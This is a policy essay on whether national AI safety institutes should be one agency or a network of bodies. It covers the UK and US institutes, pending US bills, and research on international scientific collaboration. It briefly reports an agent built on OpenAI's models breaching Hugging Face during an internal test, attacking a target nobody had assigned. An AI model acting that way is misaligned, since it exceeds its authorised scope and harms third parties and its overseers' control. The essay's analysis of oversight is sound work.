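# How to organise national AI safety institutes: a single agency or a network of functions

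## What AI safety institutes do, and two ways to organise them

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether a user's prompts can bypass its safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and within a year seven jurisdictions had one or something similar. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. Nearly all of the early institutes had no power to give companies orders.

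A government can create one national agency to do this work, or it can divide the tasks among several bodies, some of which may be private or foreign. The choice affects who gets access to unreleased models and who is accountable when a test misses a problem.

### How the first institutes arose

The idea came from the British government. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. His science secretary told a House of Lords committee that the institute would be the taskforce's more permanent successor (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government published the institute's functions on 2 November, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

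Even then, the government split the work. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*), while the science ministry remained responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability.

The United States announced its own institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes. Its members had set up their institutes in different ways. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, contrasts the new British and American bodies with Singapore's, which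 the government created from the existing Digital Trust Centre.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest early description of the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core functions were research, standards and cooperation, each of which involved evaluations.

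The institutes were less alike in practice than on paper. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had detailed plans, $10 million and around a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' tests.

Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory powers had helped the institutes by keeping them small, quick and out of political fights. They also thought that because the institutes were part of government, companies were probably more willing to give them access to their models, since a firm that refused might be compelled to do so later. Both explanations are plausible, but the oldest institutes were eleven months old at the time, and much of the evidence consisted of plans.

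Several of these bodies have since changed name or mandate. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Because the official names keep changing, "the UK institute" and "the US centre" are safer labels.

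### The functions

Since names are such a poor guide, it helps to compare these bodies by function, meaning a task that oversight needs done. People have drawn up the list in different ways. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) has three functions: evaluation, research and information exchange. At an Oxford workshop summarised by Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, participants added standards work and coordination with regulators, and discussed how institutes should handle classified material. Seven functions cover nearly everything in dispute:

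- Evaluation is testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testing before release requires pre-deployment access, which is an outside evaluator's use of a model that the public cannot yet use.
- Research means working out how to test models better and how to make them safer. The UK government gave it a place beside evaluation because tests may have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk.
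- Standards are the agreed methods and thresholds that developers and testers follow. In Britain in 2024 the job of setting them for AI lay with a hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, outside the UK institute.
- Incident investigation is finding out what happened after a model causes harm or slips out of its developer's control. It was not a core function of any first-wave institute. NIST now lists guidance from the US centre on incident readiness and response, which is a neighbouring task.
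- Information sharing moves findings between companies, agencies and countries. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival firms can tell each other, so a trusted intermediary has some value.
- Advice to government is telling ministers and regulators what the test results mean for policy.
- Licensing and enforcement is the use of regulatory powers: legal authority to demand information, require changes, block a product or impose fines.

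A body can do the first six by agreement with the companies, but the last needs a statute. Incident investigation falls between these cases, because an investigator who cannot demand records depends on the goodwill of the firm under investigation.

### The two models

In the agency model, one national body with its own staff, budget and head is responsible for most of the functions. The body may be part of a ministry, as long as the functions are kept together under one person.

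The networked-functions model starts with a list of functions, assigns each to the body best placed to do it, and links those bodies through agreed procedures. One version is hub-and-spoke, in which a small central office coordinates work done by other organisations. The agreed procedures are part of the definition, so several offices that work on AI without rules about who passes what to whom are not a networked design.

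Existing bodies fall between the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute leans towards the single agency. It is a directorate of the science ministry, has over 100 technical staff, and handles evaluation, research, information sharing and advice itself. The US centre looks more like a hub. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main contact point in the federal government. It works with the rest of NIST on standards and coordinates evaluations with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

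Two confusions run through the debate about these models.

A single agency does not have to be a regulator. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", and an institute on those terms could take on standards and incident investigation without gaining any power to block a product. A network can also have binding powers. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for powerful models and the National Security Agency (NSA) review each model before release. A government can therefore decide how many bodies do the work separately from whether companies have to cooperate.

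Whether the testers should also enforce the rules is a separate question. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in both arrangements. Leaving regulation to others makes it easier for an institute to work with companies, while combining the two roles could make the rules technically sounder.

The EU AI Office, which both tests models and enforces the EU's AI Act, is the early example of combining the two roles, though CFG argued that it was not really a safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office had no head for its safety unit, whereas the UK institute had announced well-known research leads within 81 days. This is weak evidence against combining the roles, because the Office had to staff a far wider mandate and was given a safety institute's work as an afterthought.

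The other confusion is between dividing functions among bodies within a country and dividing them among countries. An argument for one is not an argument for the other. Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns if many national institutes ran much the same general tests. They suggested that countries specialise, with Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, taking on the governance of computing hardware because of their place in the chip supply chain. If countries should specialise in this way, Japan should do more of some things and less of others, but that doesn't settle whether it should do its share through one body or several.

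A country's expertise in biological weapons may sit in a defence laboratory. That is a good reason to involve the laboratory in domestic work, but because its knowledge is secret, it is also a reason to be cautious about involving foreigners. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also starts from functions. It lists eight and matches them to possible international bodies, such as a research project and a commission for building scientific consensus, but it does not cover how each country should organise itself internally.

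### One model under both designs

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month, and its staff have found signs that the model may help someone with modest laboratory training make a biological weapon.

Someone in government first has to obtain the model. A single agency requests it through a standing agreement or under a statute, and the company deals with one office. In a network, one member asks on behalf of the rest. In the United States that member is the US centre, CAISI. In May 2026 it announced agreements for pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions matter because testers can learn very little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. The member that obtains the model must then give the other bodies access,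 and each of them is one more place from which the model could leak.

The next step is to design the test, which requires people who know how dangerous pathogens are made and people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. An agency tries to employ both. It can still work with outsiders, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had partnered with 22 organisations for its evaluations by early 2024, but the agency's own staff choose the questions and set the pass mark. In a network, the biologists stay in their laboratory and write the biological part, a second body builds the test around it, and the procedure must specify whose view prevails if they disagree about what counts as a worrying answer. In the American arrangement, CAISI convenes a forum for this kind of exchange, the TRAINS Taskforce, made up of national security experts from several agencies.

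Suppose the test shows that the model supplies a step which amateurs usually get wrong. That result is itself dangerous, and probably classified. In an agency, the cleared testers, the head and the responsible minister all see it. In a network, it may stay with the defence or intelligence body whose knowledge went into the test, while the hub receives only a conclusion. The hub could then have to tell the company to fix something that the hub cannot fully describe. NIST gives the US centre the lead on *unclassified* evaluations, although the centre's agreements with companies do support testing in classified environments. Access is harder still for private evaluators. Josh Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors of the American bill, argues that they lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review.

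Under either design, if no public body has regulatory powers, the company decides whether to release its model. The UK government said explicitly that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The American executive order of June 2026 likewise provides for voluntary access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and rules out mandatory licensing.

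If the law does grant powers, the head of a single agency can block the release based on the agency's own test. In a network, the body with the power acts on another body's report or rules. The American bill takes the network approach, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it. Commerce would write the regulations, and the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine the model. Release would then generally depend on the company carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, however, the company could go ahead, so slow handovers between offices could lead to a release by default.

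Finally, suppose the test finds nothing, the company releases the model, and a year later someone uses it in an attack. Under the agency model, the head of the agency answers for the access, the test and the advice, and the minister answers for the head. The company answers for the release if the decision was its own. In a network, investigators must first find where the process failed. Perhaps the company handed over a weaker version of the model, the laboratory left out a method, or the hub received a warning and did not pass it on. Each body may be able to show that it did its own part. Araujo and colleagues worried about diffusion of responsibility where institutes overlap with existing organisations, and a network risks the same problem unless its procedures make one official answerable for the whole process. That official would answer for people he or she does not command, which is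 uncomfortable but not unusual in government.

In a network, however, a second body that tests the same model may catch what the first one missed, and Araujo and colleagues themselves pointed out that redundancy can be an extra line of defence. A second body also helps when a false alarm holds back a harmless model, because the company can ask it to review the result.

All of this assumes that people can find out what the procedures are. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until the White House publishes it, outsiders cannot tell what each office was required to do, or for whom.

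## The case for one national agency

In the imagined biological-weapons test, a network had problems wherever one office had to hand something to another. People who want a single agency want to remove those handovers. Many of them are Americans who were trying to save and enlarge the US centre, so they have rarely argued against a network directly. But together their reasons make a case for putting most of the functions in one place.

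Mark MacCarthy gave one of the fuller statements of this case in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025). The Trump administration was then reviewing everything its predecessor had done under a revoked executive order on AI, and MacCarthy wanted the US centre to survive. He asked Congress to authorise it permanently, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. He did not ask for power over companies. His precedent was NIST's testing of facial recognition, in which developers voluntarily submit their algorithms and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races.

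### Why put the work in one place

Few people can test a frontier model well, and their methods are immature. MacCarthy thought the science of assessing AI systems was only beginning, and he wanted a "center of excellence within the government" where companies could work with recognised experts. Without settled methods, testers learn a lot from colleagues who have recently tried something similar. A government that can hire thirty such people gets a working laboratory by putting them together, whereas splitting them into teams of six across five departments would probably leave each team without somebody important.

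The British experience gives this some support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reported that the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US centre. In the safety documents issued with their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. This suggests that a bigger institute finds more, but it is weaker evidence for concentrating the work in one agency, because no government has given the same people and money to five separate offices for comparison.

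Companies and foreign governments also want to know whom to contact. In MacCarthy's view, only a government agency has the power and authority to bring all the relevant parties together. By early 2025 the US centre had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release, and a consortium of more than 280 organisations to help with guidelines. But when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, seven officials weighed in, none of them from the centre. A company in that position cannot easily tell whose objection it has to address. However, this is an argument for a single point of contact, which the hub of a network can provide without employing everyone who does the testing.

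Some of the knowledge that testers need is secret, and so are the models. An agency with cleared staff and legal protection for company information can examine both together. In the United States, however, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies already hold much of the relevant weapons knowledge, so a new agency in the Commerce Department would have to rely on them for it. According to Transformer's sources, some members of Congress have therefore discussed housing the centre in another department, such as Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. These members also worry that Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety.

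Legislators can also hold one body to account more easily than six. As in the imagined attack, they would know to summon the agency's head, though the head could not answer for a release that the company alone had decided on.

The last reason for a single agency is that establishing it in law can help it survive a change of government. A minister can create an institute with an announcement and close it the same way. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bills, told a hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. He wanted a body with a long-term mission. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also objects that CAISI has no basis in statute, but because it fears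 that a future administration will impose diversity programmes on the centre.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that writing the centre into law was important. But he wanted it to focus on standards, whereas Obernolte called its model evaluations essential. A statute could satisfy either man, depending on which functions it lists.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, makes a more practical argument. He told Transformer that because the leading developers are American, the US government needs to know what is going on inside them and should be able to do what the UK institute does. He also thinks the chaotic response to Mythos has made officials more interested in a consistent system. Congress, he says, does little for long periods and then acts quickly after a scare. If he is right, it helps to have a competent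 body in place beforehand, because Congress will probably build on whatever already exists.

### Three grades of agency

These arguments support different kinds of agency, and it is easy to slide from a modest one to a powerful one without noticing.

- A technical adviser tests models by agreement and tells the government what it found. The UK institute and the US centre are both advisers.
- A statutory body does similar work under a law that sets out its duties and provides for its head and funding. Companies can still refuse to deal with it.
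- A regulator has regulatory powers, so companies have to cooperate.

An agency needs only an advisory role to pool experts, give companies one contact and handle secrets under security clearance. The UK institute pools experts and deals with companies as a directorate of a ministry. An agency needs a statute to be protected from ministers and accountable to a legislature. A committee can hold it to its duties more firmly if the law defines them. Accountability is also some reason to give the agency regulatory powers, since the public will want someone to answer for the release of a model itself.

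These arguments alone do not show that the agency should be able to block a product. That also depends on companies sometimes withholding a model from testers or releasing it against their advice. Josh Gottheimer relies on this premise when he argues, in MeriTalk's account, that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. Someone could accept every argument for concentration and still reject this one, as MacCarthy roughly does.

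A single agency's roles as the companies' one contact and as their regulator would also be in tension. Companies show an adviser their unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. Both of the main House texts on the centre bar any government from using information that companies share with the centre to regulate them, and a regulator could hardly promise the same. It could compel companies to hand over their models, but it would probably get less of the informal help that makes a test good.

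A government can also divide regulatory powers among several bodies. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) calls for a licence for every frontier model. A designated government entity would issue the licence, approved private auditors would examine the developer, and a neutral technical agency would set the standards. Gottheimer's bill splits the job between Commerce and the NSA. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. Neither bill makes the US centre the regulator.

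In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. The government founded the UK institute on the explicit understanding that it would not regulate, so ministers who accepted the committee's advice would have to turn the institute into a regulator or set up a separate one. A separate regulator would leave the institute's voluntary relations with companies largely intact. But Britain would have two national AI bodies, and the regulator would need the institute's evidence whenever a case depended on what a frontier model can do. A regulator concerned with human rights would also spend much of its time on matters that the institute does not test, such as how public authorities use software to make decisions about people.

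### The American bills

Congress has two main proposals for the centre. One is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Obernolte. Its details below come from the text prepared for the committee vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The other is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much larger discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

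| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the centre | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Experts hired on special terms | At most 15 | No limit |
| Listed duties | 7 | 27 |
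| Power over AI developers | None | Can charge large developers fees and refer cases to the Attorney General |

The smaller bill would do little more than turn the advisory centre into a statutory body. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, with a process for voluntary agreements covering both classified and unclassified tests. Its director would consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The director would also have the right to join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These powers directly address the complaint that officials make decisions without the centre. The bill expressly gives the centre no regulatory or enforcement authority. Bullock estimates that under the bill the centre could do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit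 more".

The 16 June text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) required the centre's director to publish standards and guidelines after consulting developers. Six days later, the substitute text dropped that duty and left the centre to support the NIST laboratories that write standards and guidelines.

The bill is also weaker than it sounds on moving the centre, because the commerce secretary only "may" study whether to transfer it to another agency of the department or make it an agency in its own right. A secretary who prefers the present arrangement can skip the study, and a study would not have to consider moving the centre to the Department of Energy.

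The Great American AI Act comes much closer to the agency model. The centre would evaluate models, do research, develop guidelines, receive reports of serious incidents within 15 days, advise the president and license private auditors. These are nearly all the functions, and the main exception is enforcement. The Attorney General would go to court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and state attorneys general could also sue. The draft therefore does not create a full regulator, though the centre would supply much of the evidence. The draft also repeats the promise that governments will not use companies' information to regulate them, and it is not obvious how that promise fits with a duty to refer audit findings for enforcement.

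The two sums are not directly comparable, because the $100 million would also pay for running the audit and incident-reporting systems. Even so, either would be a large change for an office to which Congress gave at most $10 million for 2026. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

The smaller bill was held up partly by a dispute over funding. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and end the cap on special hires. He withdrew both and said that nobody could yet know the right figure. According to Transformer, the sum was set by a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling. The bill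 is not known to have advanced beyond the committee vote. A Senate bill to put the centre into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, has been before Congress since February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

Most Democrats opposed the larger draft's plan to override many state AI laws, a dispute that has little to do with the centre. The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. On 19 November Trahan circulated a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws where they protect people more, but the new bill text had not appeared a week later. Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Russian newspaper report describes that bill as including the centre and $100 million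 a year.

Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must start again. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. So although a statutory centre has support in both parties, it is unclear when Congress might create one.

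### Objections

Critics can fairly ask what a new agency would do that existing regulators don't. Britain already has regulators for data protection, medicines, communications and finance, and each deals with AI in its own field. In Washington, other bodies keep taking on AI work. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills, one of which would create a board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including those that involve AI. The smaller House bill would require the centre's director to avoid duplicating other AI work at NIST, but it has no similar clause about other agencies.

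The best argument for a central agency over sector regulators alone is that some risks come from the model itself, not from any particular use of it. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether a bank or a hospital has bought it, and neither the banking regulator nor the medicines regulator is equipped to test for that. MacCarthy says such risks have to be managed at the level of the model. Obernolte adds that central evaluations give sector regulators tools they would otherwise each have to build. The argument is stronger for an adviser or a statutory body than for a single regulator of all AI, which would have to take over cases that sector regulators understand better or agree with each of them on how to divide responsibility.

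Concentrating the work in one agency also creates a single point of failure. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 the US centre, the main federal office for overseeing frontier models, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Advocates of the agency answer that this is why it needs a statute. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but neither House text gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal, and the smaller bill leaves publication of evaluations to the director's discretion. An administration could therefore keep the centre quiet under either law. Both laws would also expire within five years, so a body meant to be permanent would soon need Congress to renew it. To meet the objection, the drafters would need to protect the director and require publication, or accept a second tester.

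The choice of focus matters more when one body makes it. MacCarthy wanted the centre to concentrate on "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety, and he dismissed worries about out-of-control systems as a fantasy that distracted policymakers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The breach was far from the extinction scenarios MacCarthy had in mind, but an agency built to his specification would have tested whether a model could hack, and might well not have checked whether it would attack a target nobody had assigned. The June draft does count loss of control as a serious incident. A human rights committee would find other gaps, since the smaller House bill chooses which systems to evaluate by their implications for national or economic security.

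A wide mandate only partly solves the problem. The draft's 27 duties include listing occupations for job training, labelling synthetic images and helping the government fight fraud. A small staff would have to neglect some of these duties, and the agency's head would decide which ones.

Hiring is the most practical objection. Federal recruitment is slow, and pay tops out at around $250,000 by the America First Policy Institute's estimate, a fraction of what AI companies offer. Both House texts would let the commerce secretary bypass the normal hiring rules, but they cap pay at the vice president's salary. Under the smaller bill, only 15 people could join on these terms. That may be enough for a good team in one or two fields, but it is clearly too few to cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control in any depth.

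Low pay is a problem for any government body, however, and each government office in a network would face it separately. This is a modest argument for a single agency, because if a legislature will grant only 15 exceptions to its pay rules, they are more useful in one agency than split among five offices. Only the private evaluators in a network would avoid the problem, since they can pay market rates.

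## The case that science has outgrown national institutions

Some scholars of science policy argue that countries built their research institutions when most science happened within national borders, but that researchers now work in a worldwide network no government runs. These scholars would question whether a single agency should be a national body with its own experts, which nearly all its supporters assume even though they disagree about its budget and powers. On this view, a government that gathers its scientists into one self-contained institute is copying an old design, and it would do better to build links with whoever is doing the best work, at home or abroad.

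The argument is about science in general and is much older than AI safety institutes, so it makes sense to test it on science first and leave open whether AI development works the same way.

### The nation as a unit

A national innovation system consists of the firms, universities, laboratories, funders and rules within one country whose interaction produces new technology. In a 1987 book on Japan's system, the British economist Christopher Freeman argued that Western countries could learn from how MITI, Japan's trade and industry ministry, had coordinated science and technology policy for the whole country. *The Triple Helix Perspective of Innovation Systems* (Leydesdorff and Zawdie, 2010) describes the textbook picture of Japan at the time, in which the partners in the system knew beforehand what technology the others expected of them.

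In 1988 the Danish economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall built on Freeman's book and introduced the concept of "national systems of innovation". Because production and innovation depend on each other, he considered it "legitimate to take the national system of production as a starting point". Leydesdorff and Meyer (2007), in *The Scientometrics of a Triple Helix of University-Industry-Government Relations*, point out that Lundvall chose the nation as a practical unit of study and knew that innovation differs from production in important respects. Richard Nelson's 1993 collection, *National Innovation Systems*, then compared fifteen countries. National patterns can differ a lot, even between neighbours. Cars matter greatly to German industry but hardly at all to the Dutch economy, which leans towards services.

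The systems these economists described had familiar public institutions. Research councils fund projects that scientists propose and other scientists judge. National laboratories keep expensive equipment and permanent staff, sometimes for secret work. Standards institutes such as NIST maintain measurement standards, and mission agencies such as NASA pursue goals the government sets.

The American charter for much of this was *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, sent to the president in July 1945. Bush wanted the government to keep funding basic science in peacetime, mostly in universities, while letting the scientists decide how to do it. He also wanted a single National Research Foundation to cover natural science, medicine and defence.

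Vannevar Bush did not get the single agency he had proposed. President Truman vetoed a 1947 bill for a science foundation, partly because he would not have been able to appoint its director. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, other agencies had taken charge of medical, nuclear and naval research. *Measuring the Knowledge Base* (Leydesdorff and Scharnhorst, 2003), which cites Bush, says that in the decades after the war countries organised social functions into institutions "on a one-to-one basis". So the American system was national, but it never had a single centre. Critics who call such institutions out of date are objecting to the national border, not to having one big agency.

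### Researchers choose their own partners

Wagner and Leydesdorff (2005), in *Network Structure, Self-Organization and the Growth of International Collaboration in Science*, asked why scientists were writing so many more papers with co-authors in other countries. They counted records in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, for 1990 and 2000. The figures below for authors per record come from dividing their totals.

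| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 590,841 | 778,446 |
| Records with authors in more than one country | 51,596 | 121,432 |
| International share | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| Countries in the large cooperating core | 37 | 54 |
| Authors per record | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Wagner and Leydesdorff found the usual explanations for the growth of international collaboration inadequate. Collaboration was growing in every field, including those that need little equipment, so the cost of shared equipment explains cases such as fusion research but not the overall trend. Geophysics was more international than seismology, its narrower subfield, which counts against the idea that specialists look abroad because few people nearby share their interests. Nearly all collaborations begin with a meeting in person, so the internet mostly helps people who already know each other.

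Governments did have some effect. The European Union favoured research proposals with partners in two or more countries, and Scandinavian aid programmes may account for some links with Africa and Latin America. But EU policy does not explain why the core of the network also included Switzerland and the United States.

The remaining explanation was the reward system of science. Researchers want recognition and access to money and skills they lack, and a prominent partner can offer these from anywhere. Wagner and Leydesdorff therefore expected researchers to choose collaborators by reputation in any field, however governments organised it.

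To check, they examined 19,147 articles published in 65 journals in 2000, covering six fields that organise research differently. Astrophysicists gather around big shared facilities. They chose virology to represent work that funders coordinate across many sites. Geophysicists and soil scientists often depend on resources in particular places, while polymer scientists and mathematical logicians can choose partners simply for their ideas. If reputation mattered more than these differences, the six networks should look similar.

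### How preferential attachment works

The rule they had in mind is preferential attachment, in which newcomers to a network tend to link to whoever already has the most links. In its simplest form, the probability that a newcomer chooses researcher i is that researcher's number of links, k, divided by everybody's links added together:

p(i) = k(i) / (k(1) + k(2) + … + k(n))

Suppose a field has four researchers. Ana has written three papers with Ben, two with Carla and one with Dev, and there are no other joint papers. If each joint paper counts as a link for both authors, Ana has six links, Ben three, Carla two and Dev one, for a total of twelve. Newcomers choose co-authors with a probability proportional to their links, regardless of the quality of their work. The first newcomer therefore has a 50% chance of picking Ana and about an 8% chance of picking Dev. After twelve newcomers have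 joined and written one paper each, Ana will on average have about 10.5 links and Dev about 1.8, so her lead over him will have grown from five links to almost nine.

A network that grows like this ends up with a few highly connected researchers and many with hardly any links. In the simplest model, the share of researchers with k links is roughly proportional to k to the power of −3, so researchers with twenty links are about an eighth as common as those with ten. The exponents in the six fields were fairly close to −3, ranging from −2.25 in mathematical logic to −3.61 in virology.

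But the fit was good only in the middle of the range. The data deviated from it for newcomers at one end and, at the other, for an elite who no longer needed to compete for partners. Wagner and Leydesdorff themselves attributed both deviations to institutional constraints. The field data also come from a single year, so they show the shape of each network but not how anyone chose partners, and other processes can produce a similar shape.

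A bigger gap in the argument is that preferential attachment explains who gets the partners but not why more of them live abroad, since researchers can favour famous partners just as easily within one country. More ordinary changes may account for part of the rise in international collaboration. Teams got larger, and a paper with more authors is more likely to include someone from another country. Science also spread to more places. If one country has 80% of the scientists and another has 20%, 32% of pairs formed at random will cross the border. If the split is even, half will, without any change in what researchers want.

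Wagner and Leydesdorff accepted that their data were consistent with growing scientific capacity as a cause. They rejected explanations mainly because none could account for the growth alone, though several together might. So the study is fairly good evidence that governments did not direct most of the growth, but weaker evidence that the search for recognition caused it.

### The network since 2000

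International collaboration kept growing. Wagner and Cai's *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026) uses the Web of Science database and puts the share of papers with international co-authors at 4% in 1980 and 27% in 2020. The US National Science Board uses a different database and has lower figures. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) reported the board's count as 16% in 2003 and nearly 23% in 2022. AAU, an association of American research universities, gives 19% in 2012 and 22% in 2023, based on a later edition of the board's figures. The apparent dip from 2022 to 2023 may only reflect the change of edition, but growth does seem slower than in the 1990s.

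*Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, from the US government's science statistics office (NCSES), counts 3.3 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2023. About 730,000 of them, or 22%, had authors from more than one country. More than three-quarters still came from a single country, so it would be an exaggeration to say that science is no longer national. International papers are cited more, but leading researchers are also the most likely to work with colleagues abroad, and their papers might have been cited more anyway.

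Wagner and Cai also used 136.6 million publications from 2001 to 2024 to study how the network's shape had changed. Their main measure was betweenness centrality, or how often a country lies on the shortest chain connecting two others. If researchers in Chile and Kenya never publish together but both publish with Americans, the United States is the bridge between them. The American score fell from about 0.17 in 2003 to 0.035 in 2024. China's score stayed close to zero, so it did not take over as the bridge. Countries had begun to work with each other directly, and the share of countries in the network's dense core rose from 28% to 55%.

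This measure overstates the decline of the United States because it counts a link between two countries with a handful of joint papers the same as a link between two with thousands. Any go-between will therefore score lower once most pairs of countries have published something together. When Wagner and Cai took the volume of papers into account, the United States still scored about 0.9 in 2024. Other countries no longer depended on the United States to connect them, but they still did a great deal of their joint research with it.

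Wagner and Cai also change the theory to explain China's rise, because under plain preferential attachment a latecomer like Dev can never expect to catch up with Ana. They use a "fitness" model, which multiplies each participant's links by a score for attractiveness. If Dev builds an excellent laboratory and his fitness rises to six while everyone else's stays at one, his single link counts as six, and he and Ana each have a 6/17 chance (about 35%) of attracting the next newcomer. Wagner and Cai attribute China's fitness to better research and facilities. China's collaboration tended to grow before other changes in the network, but the same was true of other large countries, so they do not claim that China alone caused those changes.

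### From networked science to networked institutions

Both studies end with advice to governments. Wagner and Leydesdorff suggested funding the best-connected research wherever it takes place and giving researchers more chances to meet. Wagner and Cai want governments to scan the whole world for important ideas, link up with the leaders in each field, and make sure that the knowledge finds its way home. Turned into an argument about institutions, this advice has two premises and a conclusion:

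1. Researchers produce knowledge in a global network that governments do not direct.
2. A national body sees only part of that network.
3. Governments should therefore support functions, and links between the people who perform them, instead of building self-contained national institutions.

Neither study states the claim this strongly, and both leave plenty for national policy to do. But the claim would count against a single national institute only in this strong form.

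### Who pays for the network

The first premise is true of how researchers choose their partners, but much less true of the resources they need to do research. NCSES's *Discovery* puts global spending on research and development at $3.48 trillion in 2024. Cobb (2026), writing for FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that the United States and China accounted for 59% of global R&D spending. Businesses do most American R&D, but universities and public laboratories depend heavily on funding from their own government. For example, a biologist in Ohio who can choose a partner in Munich still needs somebody in America to pay for her laboratory.

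A government can also decide to cut research funding. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), the US president has proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.75 billion to $4 billion, while China is putting $138 billion into a state-backed venture fund for strategic technologies. If Congress approved a cut that large, many American researchers would have much less to offer a foreign partner.

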